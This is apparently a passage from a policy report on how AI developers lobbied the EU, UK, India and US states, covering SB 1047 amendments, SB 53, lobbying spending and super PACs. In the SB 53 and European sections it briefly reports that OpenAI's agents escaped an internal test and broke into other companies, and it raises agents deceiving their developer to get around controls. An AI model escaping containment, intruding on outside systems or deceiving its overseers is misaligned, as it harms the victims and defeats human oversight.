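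In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of its digital omnibus package, and the Parliament and Council adopted one in 2026. The start date for the high-risk rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun on schedule.

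The chief executives got 12 to 16 months of the 24 they wanted, and only for part of the law. Frontier developers got no extra time for their models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, accusing the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". There was also a practical problem that had little to do with lobbying. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were badly behind, so companies had no finished standards to follow.

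### Sunak, Bletchley and access to models

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at Downing Street on 24 May 2023, the same day Altman talked about leaving the EU. The joint statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two months earlier, Sunak's government had published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators without a new law.

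After the meeting, Sunak's language changed quickly, but his policy changed less. He was already interested in AI, and had announced £100 million for a government AI taskforce in April. The three executives gave him a much more dramatic account of the subject, and in June he was able to announce that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. In October he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", but also that companies should not be "marking their own homework".

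Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China did not join that agreement, which was not legally binding. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

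The companies were slow to give the British institute access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most had still not let it test models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Within months Anthropic had shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute before releasing it, and late that year the British and American institutes jointly tested a newer version of that model and OpenAI's o1.

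By December 2026, pre-release testing had become routine. Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore wrote in a parliamentary answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The companies had therefore roughly kept their promise to Sunak, about a year late. They still choose what to share and when, and the institute cannot stop a release.

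### Britain's turn to security and investment

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI testing body the AI Security Institute, said the institute would not work on bias or free speech, and signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. OpenAI signed a similar agreement in July. During President Trump's state visit that September, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain.

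It is hard to say how much the companies' appeals had to do with this, because Labour badly wanted economic growth and Trump's administration disliked foreign regulation of American technology. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Nothing suggests that he expected these roles in 2023, but they make his account of those meetings less independent.

Britain's dependence on the companies became obvious in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. Years of cooperation on testing had not guaranteed Britain access.

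### New Delhi and Beijing

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in February 2026. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, but the Indian government named its own the AI Impact Summit. The government wanted investment, wider access to AI, and models that work well in Indian languages.

Altman told the summit that the world urgently needed safeguards and might need an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The countries present instead endorsed a non-binding declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The developers pledged to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

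The companies did better commercially. OpenAI announced a data-centre partnership with the Tata group, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the software company Infosys. Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave the executives prominent places on stage. The summit was a success for the companies on access and investment, but Altman's most ambitious request produced no result.

Chinese developers' appeals to Beijing are much harder to follow. In one documented case, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang was collecting comments on his annual report to the legislature. State media showed Liang at the table but did not publish his remarks, so the case is good evidence that he had access but not of what he asked for. Beijing was already enthusiastic about AI before the meeting, as Li had included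 an "AI Plus" programme to promote AI across the economy in the previous year's report.

### How Europe answered the call to slow down

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 was addressed mainly to Washington. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that much of what Amodei wanted had already become law in Europe in August 2025, and that he did not mention it. This criticism is fair for testing and incident reports, but the AI Act does not require evaluators with employee-like access or limit the speed of progress.

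Amodei also wanted American competition authorities to let developers coordinate. European competition law would still apply to the developers, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they had nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

On 14 September, Regnier gave the Commission's first answer, saying that the EU favoured innovation but companies had to prove their services were safe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Two days later, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, went much further in her State of the Union speech. She cited the chief executives' warnings about self-improving models and told the European Parliament, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

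Ursula von der Leyen promised to invite the main AI developers to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the meeting among its official initiatives. But she gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026).

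Von der Leyen used the companies' phrase four days after Amodei's essay and gave their warnings as her reason, which is unusually good evidence that an appeal reached a leader. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that the president had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The appeal had much less effect on policy. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed von der Leyen's directness but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

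National governments and European companies were more hostile. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to consolidate their position. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development, which Amodei had not proposed, was unrealistic given Europe's need for digital sovereignty.

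Lescure's objection depends on who would have to slow down, because a speed limit that applied only to the leading developers would help Mistral catch up. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at Darmstadt, made the better objection that if a few large companies define what is dangerous, choose the inspectors and get an exemption from competition law, "that is no longer genuine regulation". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted AI development to accelerate even though OpenAI's agents had broken into his company, but he endorsed Amodei's embedded evaluators.

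In November the EU's 27 national leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. They had invited two outsiders to brief them: Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns about AI. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the agenda as "competitiveness first".

### How Britain answered

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, responded to the September warnings by urging countries to strengthen their defences, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*. Defences can limit the damage a dangerous model might do, but they don't slow AI development.

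Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November. Two days later he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He credited his recent conversations with both the AI Security Institute and the heads of the developers, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

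1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, and his government's budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence. The second and third guardrails resemble what Amodei had proposed, but none of the four limits how fast AI is developed.

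Burnham had reasons for alarm besides what the companies told him. He had asked the institute to publish a letter that briefed him on the growing risks, and he suspected that attackers had used AI in a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. Because the institute has no models to sell, its advice may have influenced him more than the companies' calls.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law to slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed one, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). Altman had threatened the EU with a similar loss of access in 2023 and withdrawn the threat within two days. The EU passed its law, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models there. Reynolds's fear still has some basis, because Britain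 is a smaller market and a law that slowed development would go further than the AI Act does.

### Did companies tell different governments different things?

| Company | To one government | To another audience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US Senate, May 2023: license the most powerful models | Reporters in London, eight days later: OpenAI may leave the EU if it cannot meet the high-risk rules |
| OpenAI | White House, March 2025: help America stay ahead of China | New Delhi summit, February 2026: putting AI under the control of one company or country could lead to ruin |
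| Meta | European Commission, July 2025: refuses the code of practice | White House, September 2026: signs an accord with outside audits |
| Anthropic | White House, September 2026: pace the frontier and require outside evaluators | Europe, the same month: cooperate globally on regulating AI |

Altman's two statements of May 2023 are technically compatible. He told the Senate that he wanted licences for later, more powerful systems, whereas the European rules might have applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. In both places he wanted the government to leave his current products alone. But a senator would have thought that OpenAI wanted strict regulation, and a European official that it wanted less. Leufer told Perrigo that the companies ask politicians to regulate them and boast about their safety measures, but "say no" when somebody proposes making those measures a legal minimum.

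OpenAI's messages to Washington and New Delhi are harder to reconcile. They are consistent only if sharing AI widely means that other countries use American models, which is roughly what OpenAI had proposed to the White House when it asked for help selling abroad. An Indian minister might reasonably have hoped that sharing AI would mean more than using American models.

Meta refused a code backed by fines but signed an accord with no penalty. According to Stanciuc, Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September 2026 that competition already gave developers an incentive to build safely. He reportedly drafted the accord about two weeks later.

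Anthropic was more consistent that September. According to *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* (Forsdick, 2026), Pip White, who runs its business in Britain and northern Europe, called for global cooperation on regulation, which matches the last step of Amodei's plan. The company's emphasis still varied with the audience. In 2025 it had written to the White House about American "dominance" in AI, a word with much less appeal to French or German leaders.

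## What companies asked for in letters, lobbying and campaign spending

Chief executives mostly discuss principles when they testify in public, but the letters their companies send before a legislature votes on a bill cover details such as how many hours a developer has to report an accident. Some of the most detailed letters come from California, which nearly adopted a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models in 2024.

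### Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down and to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing disasters such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage. Early versions would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on the plans, and would have let the state sue over a weak plan before anyone was harmed.

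On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill, but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. It argued that AI safety was too new for a state office to know which precautions worked. It wanted companies to decide what went into their safety plans, and the state mainly to punish those that had no plan or lied about it. It also proposed that if a catastrophe happened, a court could consider the quality of the developer's plan when deciding whether the developer was liable.

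Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, and the legislature passed it two weeks later. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It also draws on Calvin's list of the changes, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for a group that supported the bill.

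| Anthropic's request | What the final bill did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Limited fines to cases of harm or imminent risk, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier | Partly met |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Did so | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some powers to an existing agency | Largely met |
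| Let an existing agency raise the threshold for covered models | Let the agency update the computing threshold | Largely met |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Dropped them | Met |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Kept it | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the plan | Also protected those who report an unreasonable risk | Refused |
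| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept them in, with simpler procedures | Refused |
| Loosen the demand for precise, repeatable tests described in advance | Required developers to record specific tests before release, not before training | Partly met |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Exempted reasonable evaluation | Met |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed it | Met |
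| Exclude authorised military operations and drop a catch-all category of harm | Did neither | Refused |
| Have developers publish an edited plan instead of filing it with the new division | Required publication and a copy for the attorney general | Largely met |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the changes cost $10 million or 10% of the original, whichever is more | Set the line at $10 million | Partly met |
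| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a penalty | No longer named deletion as a penalty | Partly met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

Legislators met seven of the sixteen requests fully or largely, met four in part and refused five. Anthropic did somewhat better than this count reflects, because its main objections were to the new division and to enforcement before harm.

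The evidence that Anthropic influenced the text is unusually good. The changes came about three weeks after its letter, and Wiener said they took the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). But others had asked for some of the same changes, and Calvin writes that start-ups had also complained about the pricing rule. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and still opposed the bill.

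In a second letter on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Anthropic did not ask him to sign the bill.

Both letters are hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, when he wanted the government to require new models to pass safety tests before release. A year later his company, Anthropic, asked California not to set standards for safety plans, arguing that the science of testing was immature. Amodei had also told the senators this. Anthropic said in the August letter that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years, and 22 months later Amodei asked for a federal power to block releases.

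### OpenAI's letter and Newsom's veto

OpenAI (2024) also wrote to Wiener on 21 August, opposing the bill on the grounds that national security and competition with China are federal matters. It argued that state agencies would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It thought states should deal with narrower problems, such as biased hiring software and deepfakes.

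Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing safety plans at all, but did not discuss whether the plans, audits or deadlines were badly designed. No amendment could have satisfied it, whereas Anthropic had given Wiener a list of amendments to work through.

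Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto it, and OpenAI cited their request in its letter.

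Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons:

- By covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people used a model, and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

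OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. His first reason for the veto points towards a broader law, which none of these companies had asked for. Anthropic had praised the threshold because it spared smaller developers.

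Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of the message. He opened it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he probably did not need a letter to know how much the industry was worth to the state.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. It required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, but set no standard the plans had to meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

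Anthropic supported SB 53, along with unions, civil society groups and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both of which represent technology companies, opposed it. Three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, but Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters and opponents.

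Wiener had already narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. Among other changes, legislators:

- dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the annual revenue at which the full rules apply from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models confidential, with summaries going to the state's emergency office
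- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The last two changes have mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into other companies. Nobody died or was hurt, so under the law's definitions OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024, and lets them decide what their safety plans contain. But it omits the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. Opponents lost the vote, but they got the audits removed and the maximum fine cut by more than half.

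New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53.

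The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and called for a federal law. OpenAI could welcome this second state law more easily because it largely matched the first, and the company's usual complaint was that state laws would all be different.

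### Federal lobbying and what the forms leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic barely lobbied the federal government in 2023. The table shows the total lobbying spending that they and Meta reported to Congress, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | about 3.0 | 2.22 in the first half |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | about 3.1 | 3.53 in the first half |
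| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 5.9 in the third quarter |

The half-year figures for 2026 come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites a *Financial Times* report. Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in those six months, roughly its usual pace, which implies about $13 million a year. Nvidia reported $640,000 for 2024, then several million dollars in 2025 as it fought over chip exports. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

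Anthropic spent more than twelve times as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly less in those six months than Meta did in the following three months. Meta's total includes lobbying on child safety, privacy and advertising, and does not show how much went to lobbying on AI.

The forms name the bills and subjects a company lobbied on and the chambers or agencies it contacted. They leave out most of what one would need to know to judge its influence:

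- whether the company supported or opposed a bill, and what changes it wanted
- how much it spent on each bill
- which officials it met
- the work of employees who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying, which can include a chief executive's dinners with senators
- advertising, research grants and other attempts to shape opinion
- lobbying of state governments, which falls under state rules.

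Different groups' totals for lobbying spending can also differ. A company's own report should include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms file reports too, so anyone who adds up all the reports counts some money twice.

The subjects listed on the forms can still show whether a company followed up on a public request. Gold reported that AI developers discussed antitrust in Washington in the third quarter of 2026. That fits Amodei's public complaint in September that competition law made it hard for developers to coordinate a slowdown.

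### The super PACs

Leading the Future, one of two networks that spent most of the AI industry's campaign money in the 2026 midterms, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

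Public First started a few months later to oppose it and campaign for stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs that back candidates from both parties, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

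In February, Anthropic (2026) said its gift to Public First Action would support public education, transparency rules and controls on chip exports. The group would also oppose federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The announcement did not mention any restriction on election spending, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money as meant for campaigns. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either of its gifts to the group to influence any candidate's election.

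This restriction matters less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, of which only $20 million came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The networks' biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him by February, when Public First's Democratic arm spent its first $450,000 for him. By the Democratic primary in June, according to Stan, the totals were more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined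 total of $21.3 million, over 40% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated an author of the RAISE Act but didn't get an opponent of regulation elected. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and its candidate lost, though it found the winner's views on AI acceptable. Bores thought the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

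Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that tracks campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI they had not asked for.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports.

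AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races over the whole campaign. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres had influenced key races.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This widely quoted result makes the AI money look even less effective than it was, because about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, which lost $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

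Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but super PACs also try to influence politicians already in office. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and White argues that much of such groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in election results. Another who saw Graham lose might worry about accepting the industry's help.

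The public also can't see where all the money goes. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Two letters about open-weight models

Companies also appeal to governments against each other. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight* model. Nvidia and Amazon signed the letter, and OpenAI joined later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

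Willison read the letter as an attempt to stop the government from banning or limiting open-weight models on safety grounds. Worrying about this was reasonable, since officials had forced two Anthropic models offline a month earlier. The signatories argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because attackers can breach them and outsiders cannot see how they fail. They also argued that a single failure does more damage if everyone depends on a few closed models, and that open models let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards.

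They also defended *distillation*, which is training one model on another's outputs. They called it a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a reply saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But it warned that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than America's, and that attackers could use models for cyber or biological attacks. It asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

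The two sides disagreed less than their letters suggested. A government could allow a developer to distil its own model and still punish a competitor that secretly collects millions of answers from Claude. The cases in between are harder, and neither position, as Willison quotes it, resolves them. On safety, the signatories are right that closed models can fail in hidden ways. Anthropic's concern about misuse is harder to answer, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

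Each side's position also suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that models run on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which distillation helps competitors copy. Anthropic took the same position when it announced its second gift to Public First Action that same week, asking for curbs on "distillation attacks".

OpenAI's position is the oddest because it also sells closed models, and days after the letter came out, its chief scientist signed the employees' request for tools to pace AI development. Pacing would be harder if the most capable models were open, since limiting a few large companies would not stop everyone else from improving models they had already downloaded.

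### OpenAI on SB 1047, channel by channel

SB 1047 resembled what Altman requested from the US Senate in May 2023, so it is a good test of whether a company asks for the same thing everywhere. The bill would have required developers to assess their models before release and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not include the licences Altman had wanted.

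| Channel | What OpenAI or its president did | Agrees with | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, May 2023 | Altman asked for federal licences, compulsory tests and audits | The letter, on federal control | The letter, on whether to support compulsory tests and audits |
| Letter, August 2024 | OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted frontier models left to the federal government | The donations, on state laws | The speech |
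| Lobbying, 2024 | OpenAI spent $1.76 million in Washington and talked to Wiener's staff for months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Donations, from August 2025 | Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future | The letter, on state laws | The speech, on how strict regulation should be |

Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency, so he could oppose a state law without contradicting himself. But in the letter, OpenAI did not ask Congress for the tests and audits. It named three federal bills it supported, which would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, shared computing resources with researchers and funded AI education, but none would have required developers to test their models.

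Lobbying records don't show what OpenAI wanted from Wiener. Federal forms don't cover work on state bills, and California's forms list the bills but not the company's position on them. In its letter, OpenAI thanked Wiener for his staff's "engagement with us over the last several months", so the two sides had discussed the bill at length. OpenAI may have privately proposed amendments that it would have accepted, but its letter did not mention any.

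Brockman's donations are the weakest evidence about OpenAI because he and his wife gave as individuals, the network started a year after the company's letter, and Altman has criticised this kind of spending. The donations still show that OpenAI's president was willing to fund a campaign against the author of a similar bill in New York.

The letter indicates that OpenAI changed its mind before May 2025, when Altman told the Senate that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous". The company had opposed a milder bill nine months earlier. In a 2022 paper to EU officials, it had also argued against treating its models as high-risk by default, which suggests that it doubted strict rules even before Altman called for licensing.

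## Studies of company influence and the charge of regulatory capture

Researchers have looked for patterns beyond single cases like OpenAI's handling of SB 1047 by interviewing policy experts and analysing thousands of public comments and news articles. Some of their results bear on the accusation that companies warn about AI to get rules that protect them from competitors.

### Interviews with policy experts in 2024

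For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees looked at a table of ways that industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered most for AI.

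| Channel | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Relying on officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
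| Media capture | 7 | Reaching officials through press coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

These counts measure the experts' concerns, not how often a channel changed a policy. Agenda-setting may have ranked first partly because the category is broad. It included both the argument that rules would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China and the companies' voluntary safety policies, which some experts expected to become the template for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where officials usually lose.

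Wei and colleagues use the narrow definition of capture, in which a policy must result from industry influence and harm the public interest. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Most of them did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. The majority feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three said developers were not yet seeking such protection because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars.

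The study is now mainly a record of early 2024, when no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. Developers have since succeeded commercially. Donations would probably rank higher today. One interviewee expected them to become important, and the industry's first big AI super PAC started 18 months later.

### The comments on the AI Action Plan

The White House's 2025 request for comments gave researchers a much larger sample. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to sort the full set by type of sender and outlook.

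They counted 16 responses from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. The civil society category includes individuals, universities and charities, but also trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The models agreed on about 99% of sender types and 85% of outlooks, though two models can make the same mistake. The researchers also instructed Gemini to treat an emphasis on American leadership as a national security outlook, so some of the results follow from their definitions.

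Their close reading confirmed that the companies disagreed. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wanted speed and light regulation, while IBM and Microsoft put more weight on trust and voluntary standards. Anthropic stood out for stressing safety.

One letter they reviewed weakens the case that Anthropic inspired the plan's centre for sharing information about AI threats. In it, True Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked for an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", the name the White House used. Anthropic had only pointed to similar centres in other industries as a model.

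Carvão and colleagues finished before the plan came out, so they could not compare the two. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and AI development. Individuals had written more about AI's impact on life, which the plan reflected less.

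This is what one would expect if companies had captured the process, but a simpler explanation is that President Trump had already ordered a plan to secure American dominance in AI, so the plan was always likely to be about development and security. Letters on the same topic can also take opposite positions. One may ask for tighter chip controls and another for looser controls, and the White House can only satisfy one of them.

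The companies did not get everything they wanted either. Carvão and colleagues describe hundreds of hostile responses, many of which called training on copyrighted creative works theft, and the plan adopted neither these respondents' position nor the companies'.

### Evidence in comments and tactics in the news

One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* tested whether this happens in public comments. The researchers collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. They checked the model's output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand.

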